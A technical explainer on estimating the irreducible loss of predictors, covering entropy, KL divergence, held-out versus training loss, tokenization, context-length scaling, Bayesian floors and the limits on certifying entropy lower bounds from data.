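# Estimating irreducible loss: how to tell how close a predictor is to optimal

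## Loss, entropy and the gap between them

The irreducible loss of a data source is the lowest average loss that any predictor of that source could reach, even with unlimited data and computing power. It is above zero whenever the source is partly random. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time still can't be sure of the next flip, and someone who knows English perfectly still can't be sure of the next word in most sentences. The rest of a predictor's loss is its excess loss, which a better predictor could remove. Researchers can measure the total loss directly, but separating the two parts is much harder because nobody knows the true probabilities behind text, speech or most other natural data.

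### Log loss, entropy and KL divergence

The loss here is log loss, also known as cross-entropy. A predictor gives each possible outcome a probability, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.693 for 0.5 and 4.605 for 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. These figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and one nat is 1.443 bits. A predictor's log loss is the average of these losses over many outcomes.

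*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that, by Shannon's source coding theorem, a predictor's log loss equals the average length per symbol, in nats or bits, of a code built from its probabilities. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, comes very close to that length in practice. Any predictor that outputs probabilities can therefore compress data, and a lower log loss means a smaller file.

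Entropy is the log loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. If outcome $y$ has true probability $p(y)$, the entropy is $H(p) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{1}{p(y)}$. Most predictors receive some context $X$, such as the preceding words or an image to label, before they predict $Y$. The true probabilities then depend on the context, and their entropy, averaged over all contexts, is the conditional entropy, $H(Y\mid X)$.

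Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with $q$ instead of $p$ when outcomes follow $p$, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes it as the additional bits needed to encode events from one distribution with a code made for another.

These definitions fit together in three lines. Write $p_X$ for the true distribution in context $X$, $q_X$ for the prediction and $L(q)$ for the expected log loss, and use the fact that $\frac{1}{q} = \frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{p}{q}$:

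$$
\begin{aligned}
L(q) &= \mathbb{E}_X \sum_y p_X(y)\log\frac{1}{q_X(y)} \\
&= \mathbb{E}_X \sum_y p_X(y)\log\frac{1}{p_X(y)} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_X \sum_y p_X(y)\log\frac{p_X(y)}{q_X(y)} \\
&= H(Y\mid X) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}(p_X\|q_X).
\end{aligned}
$$

The conditional entropy does not depend on the predictor. The KL divergence is $-\sum p\log\frac{q}{p}$, which is never negative because $\log t \le t-1$ implies $\sum p\log\frac{q}{p} \le \sum p\left(\frac{q}{p}-1\right) \le 0$. The divergence is zero only when $q$ matches $p$. So the conditional entropy is the irreducible loss, and the average KL divergence is the excess. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, make the same point with an omniscient algorithm, which knows the process generating the data and still incurs the conditional entropy on every prediction.

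Jeon and Van Roy call the excess reducible error, and Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) call it reducible loss in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) calls it Bayes regret, and other work calls it excess entropy.

### A coin with a hidden bias

A coin whose true chance of heads is 0.7 has an entropy of 0.6109 nats. A predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.6 has an expected loss of $-0.7\ln 0.6 - 0.3\ln 0.4 = 0.6325$ nats, an excess of 0.0216 nats over the entropy. A perfect predictor of a second coin, whose chance of heads is about 0.672, has the same expected loss.

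| True chance of heads | Probability given to heads | Log loss (nats) | Irreducible loss (nats) | Excess (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6109 | 0.6109 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6325 | 0.6109 | 0.0216 |
| 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.6325 | 0.6325 | 0 |

Someone who knows only the loss cannot tell the flawed predictor in the second row from the perfect one in the third. The excess loss is also small relative to the error that causes it. An error of ten percentage points raises the loss by only 3.5 per cent. The excess grows roughly with the square of the error, so a predictor at 0.65 has an excess of 0.0056 nats. Over a thousand flips, the optimal code takes about 881 bits and the code built from 0.6 takes about 912.

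For a coin, we can count the heads over a few thousand flips and compare the frequency with 0.6. We can rarely do the same for text, because most long passages of context occur only once in a corpus. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use the example of a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A human reader is certain who feared violence, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that splits its probability evenly between the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of 0.693 nats, all of it excess. A perfect predictor of a fair coin has the same loss but no excess. Arora and Goyal conclude that nobody can compute the excess from the corpus alone, and that people have to supply the missing knowledge of the entropy.

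### Training loss and held-out loss

The identity concerns expected loss on fresh outcomes. Loss on the data used to fit the predictor can fall below the entropy. Suppose someone flips the 0.7 coin ten times, gets eight heads and sets the predictor to 0.8. The loss on those ten flips is 0.500 nats, well below the entropy of 0.611, because the predictor was fitted to a sample that happened to have more heads than expected. On new flips its expected loss is 0.639, worse than that of the predictor at 0.6. A predictor with more storage could record all ten flips and reach a training loss of zero.

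Neural networks can store a substantial amount of their training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on strings of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so any loss below the entropy must come from memorization. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network), and one with 6.86 million parameters held roughly 25 million bits. If the training set contains less information than that, a model of this size can drive its training loss close to zero, but its loss on new random strings can never drop below the entropy.

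In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, Shin and Kim (2026) generated sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, so that they could calculate the irreducible loss exactly. They then trained models on many passes over the same two million tokens. In every run, the training loss fell far below the irreducible loss, while the loss on separate data reached a minimum and then rose. When they gave the same model abundant data instead, the loss on separate data rose by at most 0.004 nats after its minimum. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the rise began early in an experiment with 100 passes over a small text corpus. Validation loss reached its minimum of 4.015 at pass 16 and rose steadily for the rest of training.

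Held-out loss, the log loss on data that played no part in training or in choosing the model, avoids this problem and is the relevant loss for judging optimality. Arora and Goyal note that training and test loss end up almost equal when a model passes over a very large corpus only once or a few times. But models can memorize strings while they are still learning to generalize. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) counts a string as memorized once its training loss drops below the lowest loss the model reaches on it without having trained on it. By that test, models had often memorized many strings before their loss on unseen strings reached its minimum. Training loss can therefore be too low even when the model generalizes best.

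### Tokens, nats and bytes

Most language models do not predict letters. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and the model predicts one token at a time. Longer tokens carry more information each, so two models with different tokenizers can have very different losses per token on the same text and still predict it equally well. The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes of text, which is the same for every model:

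$$
\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{nats per token}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes per token}}.
$$

*Parameter Golf* (2026), which analyses a challenge to build compact language models, gives figures that can be used to convert bits per byte to nats per token. The baseline model has a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, averages about 2.4 bytes per token and scores 1.2244 bits per byte. Multiplying the score by $\ln 2$, or 0.693, gives 0.849 nats per byte, and multiplying that by 2.4 gives about 2.04 nats per token. A vocabulary of 8,192 tokens averages about 3.7 bytes per token, so a model that used it and compressed the text equally well would have a loss of 3.14 nats per token, which is 1.1 nats higher only because the tokens are longer.

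*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) disputes the common claim that loss per byte is independent of the tokenizer, using models that have learned nothing and give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. On English web text, the loss per byte of such models is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000, and it differs by 0.88 bits between two published tokenizers with the same vocabulary size. This matters for comparing tokenizers, but less for estimating the distance to an optimum, because the paper also shows that only the true distribution gets the lowest loss per byte and that identical predictions get the same loss under any tokenizer. The irreducible loss per byte is thus a property of the text, while the tokenizer affects how far above it an untrained model starts.

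### Who needs the excess

Anyone deciding whether to train further needs to know the excess loss, because the total loss makes progress look smaller than it is. Arora and Goyal quote the curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla language models in 2022, $L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^{0.34} + 410.7/D^{0.28}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Going from 10 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens to ten times as much of both lowers this loss from 2.11 to 1.86 nats per token, or 12 per cent. If the constant 1.61 is the entropy, the excess has halved, from 0.50 to 0.25. The same applies when comparing compressors. On flips of the 0.7 coin, an improvement from 0.64 to 0.63 nats shortens the file by less than 2 per cent but removes a third of the excess. The excess also matters for safety arguments that assume a predictor is near its optimum.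 One such argument, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is simplest at the exact minimum of the training loss. Even a small excess needs care in these arguments because it is an average over contexts. An excess of 0.02 nats could mean a slight error everywhere, or no error in 99 contexts out of 100 and an error of 2 nats in the last.

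### What a procedure can yield

Each procedure for natural data gives an upper bound on the irreducible loss, a lower bound on the excess loss, or an extrapolated estimate. These support different claims, and none of the procedures measures the excess directly.

Any predictor's expected loss on fresh data is an upper bound on the irreducible loss, because the KL term cannot be negative. *Disambiguatory Signals are Stronger in Word-initial Positions* (2021) uses held-out loss this way to bound the entropy of the characters in words, and notes that the bound tightens as the model improves. For the 0.7 coin, predicting 0.6 gives an upper bound of 0.6325 nats, and predicting 0.65 lowers it to 0.6165.

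That second predictor also gives a lower bound on the excess loss of the one at 0.6. Because it attains a loss of 0.6165, the predictor at 0.6, whose loss is 0.6325, must have an excess of at least 0.0160 nats. The true excess is 0.0216 nats. A lower bound like this can refute a claim that a predictor is near-optimal, but proving such a claim requires an upper bound on the excess. That in turn requires a lower bound on the entropy, which the data alone do not supply.

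Extrapolation estimates the irreducible loss itself, as with the 1.61 in the Chinchilla curve. The estimate may be too high or too low, and its accuracy depends on the assumption that the fitted curve holds beyond the models anyone has trained. Errors in the estimate matter more as predictors improve, because the excess loss gets smaller. For web text from August 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a central value of 0.317 nats per byte and repeated their fits over a range from 0.260 to 0.334. For a model with a loss of 0.50 nats per byte, that range puts the excess between 0.17 and 0.24. For a model at 0.36, the excess is between 0.026 and 0.100, a range of nearly a factor of four.

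## Deciding which optimum the predictor is measured against

A predictor can be close to one optimum and far from another. The irreducible loss depends on how much context the predictor receives and which text it has to predict. It also depends on whether the optimal predictor knows the true probabilities or has to infer them from finite data. The training objective matters too, because some objectives have a minimum known in advance and log loss does not. A claim that a model is within 0.05 nats of optimal is ambiguous unless its author specifies all four.

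### How much context

More context cannot raise the irreducible loss, because a predictor can ignore the extra symbols. The entropy rate is the limit of the irreducible loss per symbol as the context grows indefinitely. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) assumes that the conditional entropy of text falls towards this limit as a power law in the context length.

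Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how language models' loss falls with position in the text. They used OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and a 1.7-billion-parameter model of their own, trained on at least a hundred times less data than the others. They fed each model real text and recorded its log loss on the next token, which they call the code length, at each position up to 4,096 tokens (2,048 for their own model). To compare models with different tokenizers, they converted tokens to characters, at 3.6 to 4.8 characters per token.

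On C4, a filtered collection of web pages, they averaged results across 30,000 strings for each model. The code length was still falling at about 10,000 characters, and three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000. They then used OLMo 2 1B to compare three kinds of text. A smaller analysis covered all four models on nine corpora, including news and stories.

| Text | Strings | Tokens per string | Code length at long contexts |
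|---|---|---|---|
| C4 web pages | 61,280 | 4,096 | Still falling near 10,000 characters |
| English Wikipedia | 83,360 | 4,096 | Still falling well beyond 1,000 characters |
| Gutenberg poetry | 6,220 | 2,048 | Higher than the others, and seems to level off |

The code length is only an upper bound on the conditional entropy at each context length, so the entropy of the text need not fall or level off where the code length does. The code length for poetry may level off because the models cannot use distant lines of verse, even if a better predictor could. When Scheibner and colleagues tracked their own model during training, its loss at long contexts improved much more slowly than its loss at short ones. They leave open whether the differences between genres come from the texts or from the models' training data.

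Part of the fall in the C4 curve may have nothing to do with context. Each string starts within about 100 characters of the beginning of a document, so a longer context also means a later position on the page, and later passages of long web pages may be easier to predict for some other reason. There is some evidence of long-range structure from a method that doesn't use a language model. Scheibner and colleagues counted pairs of characters at fixed distances and found a weak statistical dependence between characters thousands of positions apart.

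### Hilberg's conjecture

Nobody knows whether the fall ends at a positive value. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published an experiment in which people guessed the next character of English text, and he took the results to suggest a plateau at around 100 characters of context. Dębowski (2011), in *Excess entropy in natural language*, recounts how the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted about a dozen of Shannon's data points on logarithmic axes in 1990. They lay roughly on a straight line, and Hilberg conjectured that the entropy $H(n)$ of a block of $n$ characters grows like $\sqrt{n}$. The entropy per character would then vanish:

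$$
H(n) \approx A\sqrt{n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{H(n)}{n} \approx \frac{A}{\sqrt{n}} \to 0.
$$

An entropy rate of zero would mean a long enough past determines the next character. Dębowski finds this unrealistic, but adds that he may be wrong. The square-root law predicts a tenfold drop between 100 and 10,000 characters of context, but the code lengths of Scheibner and colleagues fall much more slowly. Still, the code lengths don't level off, which Scheibner and colleagues consider consistent with a limit of zero.

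A weaker version of the conjecture concerns mutual information, the amount by which knowing one block of text reduces the entropy of another. It holds that the mutual information between adjacent blocks of length $n$ grows as a power of $n$. This could be true whatever the entropy rate is. If $H(n) = hn + An^\beta$, where $h$ is the entropy rate, the mutual information is

$$
2H(n) - H(2n) = A\,(2 - 2^\beta)\,n^\beta,
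$$

and $h$ has cancelled. *L²M* (2025) makes this point about the two versions. Evidence that distant parts of a text share information therefore cannot show that the entropy rate is zero.

According to *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023), most researchers suppose that the rate is positive. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so the observed scaling may be an effect of finite length. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) reports noise of about 0.02 bits per character in the code-length curves for long contexts. Because the curves are this noisy and stop near 10,000 characters, they cannot show whether the limit is zero or a positive value somewhat below their last point.

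A usable claim must therefore specify a finite context and how the loss is averaged. A reported loss usually averages over every position in the window, including the early ones where the model has seen almost nothing. The floor for that average is $H(n)/n$, which is higher than the conditional entropy at the end of the window. Under the square-root law it would be twice as high, since $H(n)/n$ is $A/\sqrt{n}$ and the next character adds $A/(2\sqrt{n})$ to the block entropy.

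### Which text

Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, and a corpus is a sample from one, so anyone estimating entropy from a corpus has to decide which distribution it represents. In *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013), Dębowski asks whether that distribution should cover one register of one language or any register of any language. He doubts that anyone can name a correct distribution for natural-language texts.

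Even ordinary data cleaning changes the optimum a predictor is measured against. The C4 curves describe web pages that are at least 4,096 tokens long and whose text is drawn entirely from a set of 93 common characters. Short pages, and pages with unusual symbols or other scripts, could have a different irreducible loss.

The optimum also depends on the period the data covers. The usual definition of the entropy rate assumes that the source is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* describes the stationary distribution of language as hypothetical. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time in one year and 50 per cent in the next. Its entropy is 0.325 nats per flip in the first year and 0.693 in the second. For an equal mix of flips from both years, the irreducible loss is 0.509 nats per flip if the predictor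 knows the date of each flip. If it knows neither the date nor any other flips, the loss is 0.611, the same as for a coin with a constant 70 per cent chance of heads.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 in the first year and 0.5 in the second. A predictor that always gives heads 0.9 is optimal in the first year. In the second, its loss is 1.204 nats per flip, of which 0.511 is excess, although the predictor has not changed. A language model faces the same problem with text written after its training data ends. Scheibner and colleagues included BBC articles partly because the articles are dated, so models can be tested on text they could not have trained on. New names and events raise a model's loss on such text, and whether that increase counts as excess depends on what the ideal predictor is allowed to know.

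### The true distribution or the best inference

The 0.7 coin's entropy of 0.6109 nats per flip is the expected loss of someone who already knows the bias. Someone who does not know the bias has to learn it from the flips. The Bayes predictor does this by averaging over all possible biases, weighting each by its probability given the flips so far. If every bias is equally likely at first, it gives heads a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ heads in $n$ flips.

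The product of its predictions is the probability that it gave to the whole sequence:

$$
\int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}.
$$

Its total loss is therefore $\ln(n+1) + \ln\binom{n}{k}$. Write $h(\theta)$ for the entropy of a coin with bias $\theta$. Stirling's approximation for factorials gives $\ln\binom{n}{k} \approx n\,h(k/n) - \tfrac12\ln n$ plus a constant. Half of the $\ln n$ from the first term survives, and the expected total loss exceeds the entropy by

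$$
\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] - n\,h(\theta) \approx \tfrac12\ln n - \tfrac12\ln\bigl(2\pi e\,\theta(1-\theta)\bigr).
$$

For the 0.7 coin, the difference is 2.8 nats over a thousand flips and 6.3 over a million. A code built with the true bias uses 881 bits for the thousand flips, and the Bayes predictor uses about 885. The extra loss from having to learn the bias keeps growing in total, but tends to zero per flip.

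The same thousand flips therefore have two loss floors. A predictor that happens to start at 0.7 will beat the Bayes predictor on this particular coin, but no predictor can beat it on average when all biases are equally likely, as its prior assumes. The extra loss from learning the bias is irreducible if the source is defined as "a coin with a random bias", but excess if the source is defined as "this coin".

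The same ambiguity affects long contexts in language, because a reader learns about a text while reading it. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* attributes the slow decline of the code-length curves to remaining uncertainty about the text's effective grammar. The extra loss would then come from learning, as with the coin, but it would be much larger. In *Hilberg Exponents* (2014), the mutual information between blocks grows like $\ln n$ for sources with a fixed number of unknown parameters, whereas for language it is conjectured to grow as a power law. Between a thousand and a million symbols, $\tfrac12\ln n$ rises from 3.5 to 6.9, while a power law such as $\sqrt{n}$ rises from 32 to 1,000.

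Which floor to use depends on the question. The true distribution is the right standard for asking how predictable a text is. The Bayes predictor is the right one for asking whether a model has learned everything that its data could teach it, and on some synthetic sources researchers can compute it exactly. (The best predictor that fits within a given compute budget is yet another standard.)

Bengio and colleagues rely on this distinction in their 2026 safety argument for Scientist AI, a proposed predictor that would assign probabilities to statements in natural language. Its target is the Bayesian posterior $P_n$ given a fixed dataset, not the unknown true distribution $P^*$. More computation brings the predictor closer to $P_n$, but bringing $P_n$ closer to $P^*$ takes more data. With too little data or a bad prior, a predictor that matches $P_n$ exactly can still be wrong about the world.

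### Objectives whose minimum is zero

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective $J$ that is never negative and is zero only when the predictor agrees with the posterior $P_n$ on every query. They do not construct such an objective. With one, checking whether $J$ is zero would establish whether the predictor had reached the posterior.

They use the levels above zero to argue about imperfect predictors, which they sort into narrow bands of nearly equal loss. Predictors in the same band therefore disagree with the posterior by about the same total amount. Some predictors in each band are dangerous, meaning that using them would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set threshold even with a safety filter in place. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C$ the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction within a band.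 The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most $C \times R$. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the bound would be one in 10,000.

The bound covers every stage of training, but nobody can compute $R$ or $C$ directly, and the paper gives only informal reasons for expecting both to be small. The algebra would work for any loss, but because the minimum here is zero, a band's position indicates how far its members are from the posterior.

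Log loss on data does not meet these conditions. After eight heads in ten flips, the constant prediction with the lowest loss on those flips is 0.8, but the Bayes predictor gives 0.75. On fresh data, the lowest expected log loss is the unknown entropy, not zero.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, show how an objective can avoid this problem. They are neural networks that build an object in steps and learn to produce each object $x$ with a probability proportional to a score $R(x)$ that people can compute. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives one of their training objectives, the trajectory balance loss, for a path $\tau$ that ends in $x$:

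$$
\ell(\tau) = \left(\log\frac{Z\,p_F(\tau)}{p_B(\tau\mid x)\,R(x)}\right)^2.
$$

Here $p_F(\tau)$ is the probability of building $x$ along that path, $p_B(\tau\mid x)$ is the probability of following the same path in reverse when the network takes $x$ apart, and $Z$ is a learned constant. If the loss is zero on every path, then $Z\,p_F(\tau) = p_B(\tau\mid x)\,R(x)$. The backward probabilities of all paths to $x$ sum to one, so summing this equation over those paths shows that the network builds $x$ with total probability $R(x)/Z$, as intended.

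Suppose heads has a score of 7 and tails a score of 3, so $Z$ is 10. A network that produces heads with probability 0.6 has a balance loss of 0.024 on heads and 0.083 on tails, an average of 0.047 over its own samples. At 0.7 both losses are zero. Someone who doesn't know the entropy can therefore tell from the positive average that the network is wrong, but couldn't tell from its log loss of 0.6325. The average balance loss differs from the excess log loss, which is 0.0216 nats here, so converting one to the other still requires theory like that in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026), which relates expected balance losses to errors in the final distribution.

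All this depends on having the scores. For a Bayesian posterior over theories, the score is a theory's prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose training with this score. They caution that researchers have so far tried these methods only on specialised theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate. Nobody has the scores for the true distribution of English, only samples from it. A balance loss can therefore show how far a predictor is from the posterior, but how far the posterior is from the true distribution remains unknown.

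### What zero leaves unchecked

A loss of zero on the sampled cases does not guarantee a loss of zero on the rest. If the example had a third object with a score of 10, the correct probabilities would be 0.35, 0.15 and 0.5. A network that produced only the first two objects, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, could keep $Z$ at 10 and have zero loss on every path it sampled, while missing half of the distribution. *Avoid What You Know* illustrates a milder case, in which a network keeps sampling a region it already fits well and misrepresents other regions of high probability.

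For Scientist AI, $J$ is an average over queries from a training distribution. If 10,000 random queries all had zero loss, one could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 queries from that distribution had a positive loss. This sample would provide no evidence about queries that the distribution never produces. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a minimum weight on safety-relevant queries. They assume that the predictor converges to the posterior on queries that arise in use, but accept that it may remain overconfident on rare ones after finite training.

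Held-out log loss has an advantage here because its test cases come from the source. A predictor that gave the third object almost no probability would incur a very large loss as soon as that object appeared.

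## Why data bound the irreducible loss from above but not from below

Held-out loss can give an upper bound on the irreducible loss. A lower bound is much harder to establish, because it requires ruling out every predictor with a lower loss, including those nobody has built. Without assumptions about the source, any feasible amount of text supports only a lower bound close to zero.

The upper bound needs very little. A predictor's expected log loss is never below the entropy, and its average loss on independent samples approaches its expected loss at a known rate. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give the standard margin of error. If the loss on one sample always lies between 0 and $F$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average over $N$ samples is within

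$$
F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}
$$

of the expected loss. Suppose each sample is a document of 4,000 bytes, and the predictor never gives any byte a probability below 1/2,560. Its loss is then at most 7.85 nats per byte, or about 31,400 nats per document. With a million documents, the margin at 99 per cent confidence is 51 nats per document, or 0.013 nats per byte. With $10^{12}$ documents it is 0.05 nats per document.

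### Contexts that occur only once

Suppose a dataset pairs each context with the symbol that followed it, and no context occurs twice. Two different sources could have produced it. One flips a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads after every context. The other looks up the next symbol in a fixed table with one entry for every possible context, filled in beforehand by flipping the same coin once per entry. The irreducible loss is 0.611 nats for the coin and zero for the table, because a predictor that knew the table would always be right.

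As long as no context repeats, every look-up uses a fresh entry, so the two sources produce any given set of data with the same probability. No test can tell them apart, however much computing power it uses. If a procedure's lower bound is correct at least 99 per cent of the time for every source, it must be zero or less at least 99 per cent of the time on data from a table, where the irreducible loss is zero. The same must then hold on data from the coin, where the irreducible loss is 0.611.

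Most people would dismiss the table as absurd for natural text because of their assumptions about which sources are plausible, which don't come from the data. Parts of real text also behave like the table, as in the earlier example of the councilmen and the demonstrators, where the context has only one right answer.

### A hidden list of documents

Short contexts do repeat. The empty context before the first word occurs in every document, so the data can show that documents vary. The following argument gives an upper bound on how much entropy we can certify from $N$ documents drawn independently from a distribution $p$.

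1. Draw $M$ documents from $p$ and put them on a list that the analyst never sees.
2. Define a new source that picks an entry from the list uniformly at random each time. It has at most $M$ different outcomes, so its entropy is at most $\ln M$, however large the entropy of $p$.
3. Draw $N$ documents from the new source. There are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of draws, and each pair has a $1/M$ chance of using the same entry. The chance of any repeat is therefore below $N^2/2M$.
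4. If no entry repeats, the $N$ documents are just $N$ independent draws from $p$, and nothing about them reveals the list.
5. Set $M = 50N^2$, which puts the chance of a repeat below 1 per cent. A lower bound that is correct 99 per cent of the time for every source can exceed $\ln M$ on at most 1 per cent of samples from the list. It can therefore exceed $\ln M$ on at most 2 per cent of samples from $p$.

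The ceiling is $\ln 50N^2$, or $2\ln N + 3.9$ nats.

McAllester and Stratos prove a similar result with a different construction. They keep the $kN^2$ most probable outcomes of a distribution and spread the remaining probability evenly over another $kN^2$ outcomes, which a sample is unlikely to repeat. The resulting distribution has entropy at most $\ln(2kN^2)$. For $N \ge 50$, a lower bound on entropy that holds with 99 per cent confidence for every distribution will be at most $2\ln N + 5$ at least 96 per cent of the time. The 5 could be lowered to $\ln 68$, or about 4.2, because $k = 34$ already gives 96 per cent. The proof covers lower bounds computed from the number of outcomes that occur once, twice and so on. It also limits lower bounds on mutual information, which cannot exceed entropy.

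For $10^{12}$ documents, $2\ln N$ is 55.3 nats and the full ceiling is 60.3. A 4,000-byte document that a model predicts at 0.5 nats per byte has a code length of 2,000 nats, so the largest lower bound the data could support is 3 per cent of that, or 0.015 nats per byte. The ceiling grows so slowly with more data that certifying 120 nats would take about $10^{25}$ documents, and certifying 1,200 would take more than $10^{259}$. McAllester and Stratos compare a lower bound on entropy to a proof that superintelligence does not exist, because such a bound would rule out any future model with a dramatically lower loss.

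Data can establish a lower bound that reaches part of the ceiling. *Convergence Properties of Functional Estimates for Discrete Distributions* (Antos and Kontoyiannis, 2001) shows that the entropy of the observed frequencies is, on average, no higher than the true entropy, and that it is rarely far from its average. If all $10^{12}$ documents differ, the entropy of their frequencies is $\ln 10^{12}$, which gives a lower bound of about 27.6 nats on the true entropy.

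Even a lower bound of the full 60 nats would barely constrain the loss at long contexts. With $N = 10^{12}$, the hidden list has $5 \times 10^{25}$ entries, and picking one takes 59 nats. A reader who had the list could identify most documents from roughly their first 120 bytes and predict the remaining 3,900 with certainty. Cutting the documents into shorter pieces doesn't solve this. We can certify a larger share of the entropy of a ten-byte piece, but a piece is harder to predict without its context, so a lower bound for isolated pieces is compatible with an irreducible loss of zero at long contexts.

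### Guarantees, estimates and the excess loss

These results limit what can be guaranteed, but an estimate without a guarantee can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos tested estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors whose mutual information was 106.3 nats, training each estimator on batches of 128 samples. Six estimators based on lower bounds gave values between 4.9 and 62.0 nats. Their own method, which fits two predictive models and subtracts one cross-entropy from the other, gave 104.2. But the same method gave −2.6 bits on randomly paired English and German sentences, which is too low because mutual information cannot be negative. The method can also overestimate.

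McAllester and Stratos also prove that a lower bound on the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ cannot exceed $\ln N$ when the analyst knows $p$ exactly but has only $N$ samples from $q$. This does not rule out large lower bounds on excess loss, which is itself a KL divergence, because the proof relies on $q$ being known only through samples. With probability $1/N$, $q$ could draw from $p$, which would cap the divergence at $\ln N$, and the samples would often include none of those draws.

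This limit does not apply to excess loss, because the analyst has samples from $p$ and can compute the predictor's probabilities $q$ exactly. The measured gap to a better predictor is a valid lower bound on the excess, however large the gap is.

### Sources that only look random

Unlimited computing power would not help against the hidden list, because the data contain too little information. Data from other sources contain enough information, but nobody can extract it in a reasonable time. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits. No efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the seed length, can distinguish this string from fair coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Such generators exist only if some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers believe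 such functions exist but have not proved it.

Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, or 0.000256 bits per output bit. Any efficient predictor has a loss of almost exactly 1 bit per output bit, so nearly all of its loss is excess. Someone who could try all $2^{256}$ seeds would find the right one from the start of the string and predict the rest.

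In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show how a flat loss curve can be mistaken for the irreducible loss. They used cellular automata, which are rows of cells containing 0s and 1s. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Starting from random rows of 64 cells, they applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The first row determines the last, so the irreducible loss is zero for every rule.

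| Rule | Irreducible loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | Quickly reached the optimum |
| 54 | 0 | Fell slowly and kept falling with more compute |
| 30 | 0 | Made no progress |

In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues applied rule 30 only four times to rows of 32 cells and hid $h$ of the starting cells from the model. The loss did converge to $h$ bits, the uncertainty about the hidden cells. But the compute needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with $h$, as it would if the model had to try all $2^h$ combinations.

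### A floor for a given amount of computing power

One response is to measure a predictor against what is achievable with limited computing power. Finzi and colleagues define time-bounded entropy for this purpose. Let $X$ be a whole dataset, and consider every program $P$ that can assign probabilities to such datasets and sample from its own distribution within a time limit $T$. Let $P^*$ be the program that minimizes its own length $|P|$ in bits plus its expected log loss:

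$$
P^* = \arg\min_P \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)} \right\}, \qquad
S_T = |P^*|, \qquad
H_T = \mathbb{E}\log_2\frac{1}{P^*(X)}.
$$

The loss $H_T$ is the time-bounded entropy, and the length $S_T$ is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure a predictor can extract from the data within the time limit. For a pseudorandom generator with $n$ output bits, $H_T$ is close to $n$ for any time limit that grows as a power of the seed length, although the true entropy is only the length of the seed. The epiplexity is almost zero, because an efficient predictor can extract almost no structure from the output.

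$H_T$ isn't quite the lowest loss reachable in time $T$, because the definition also penalizes long programs. Any other program $Q$ within the limit satisfies $|Q| + L(Q) \ge S_T + H_T$, where $L(Q)$ is its total loss in bits, so

$$
L(Q) \ge H_T - (|Q| - S_T).
$$

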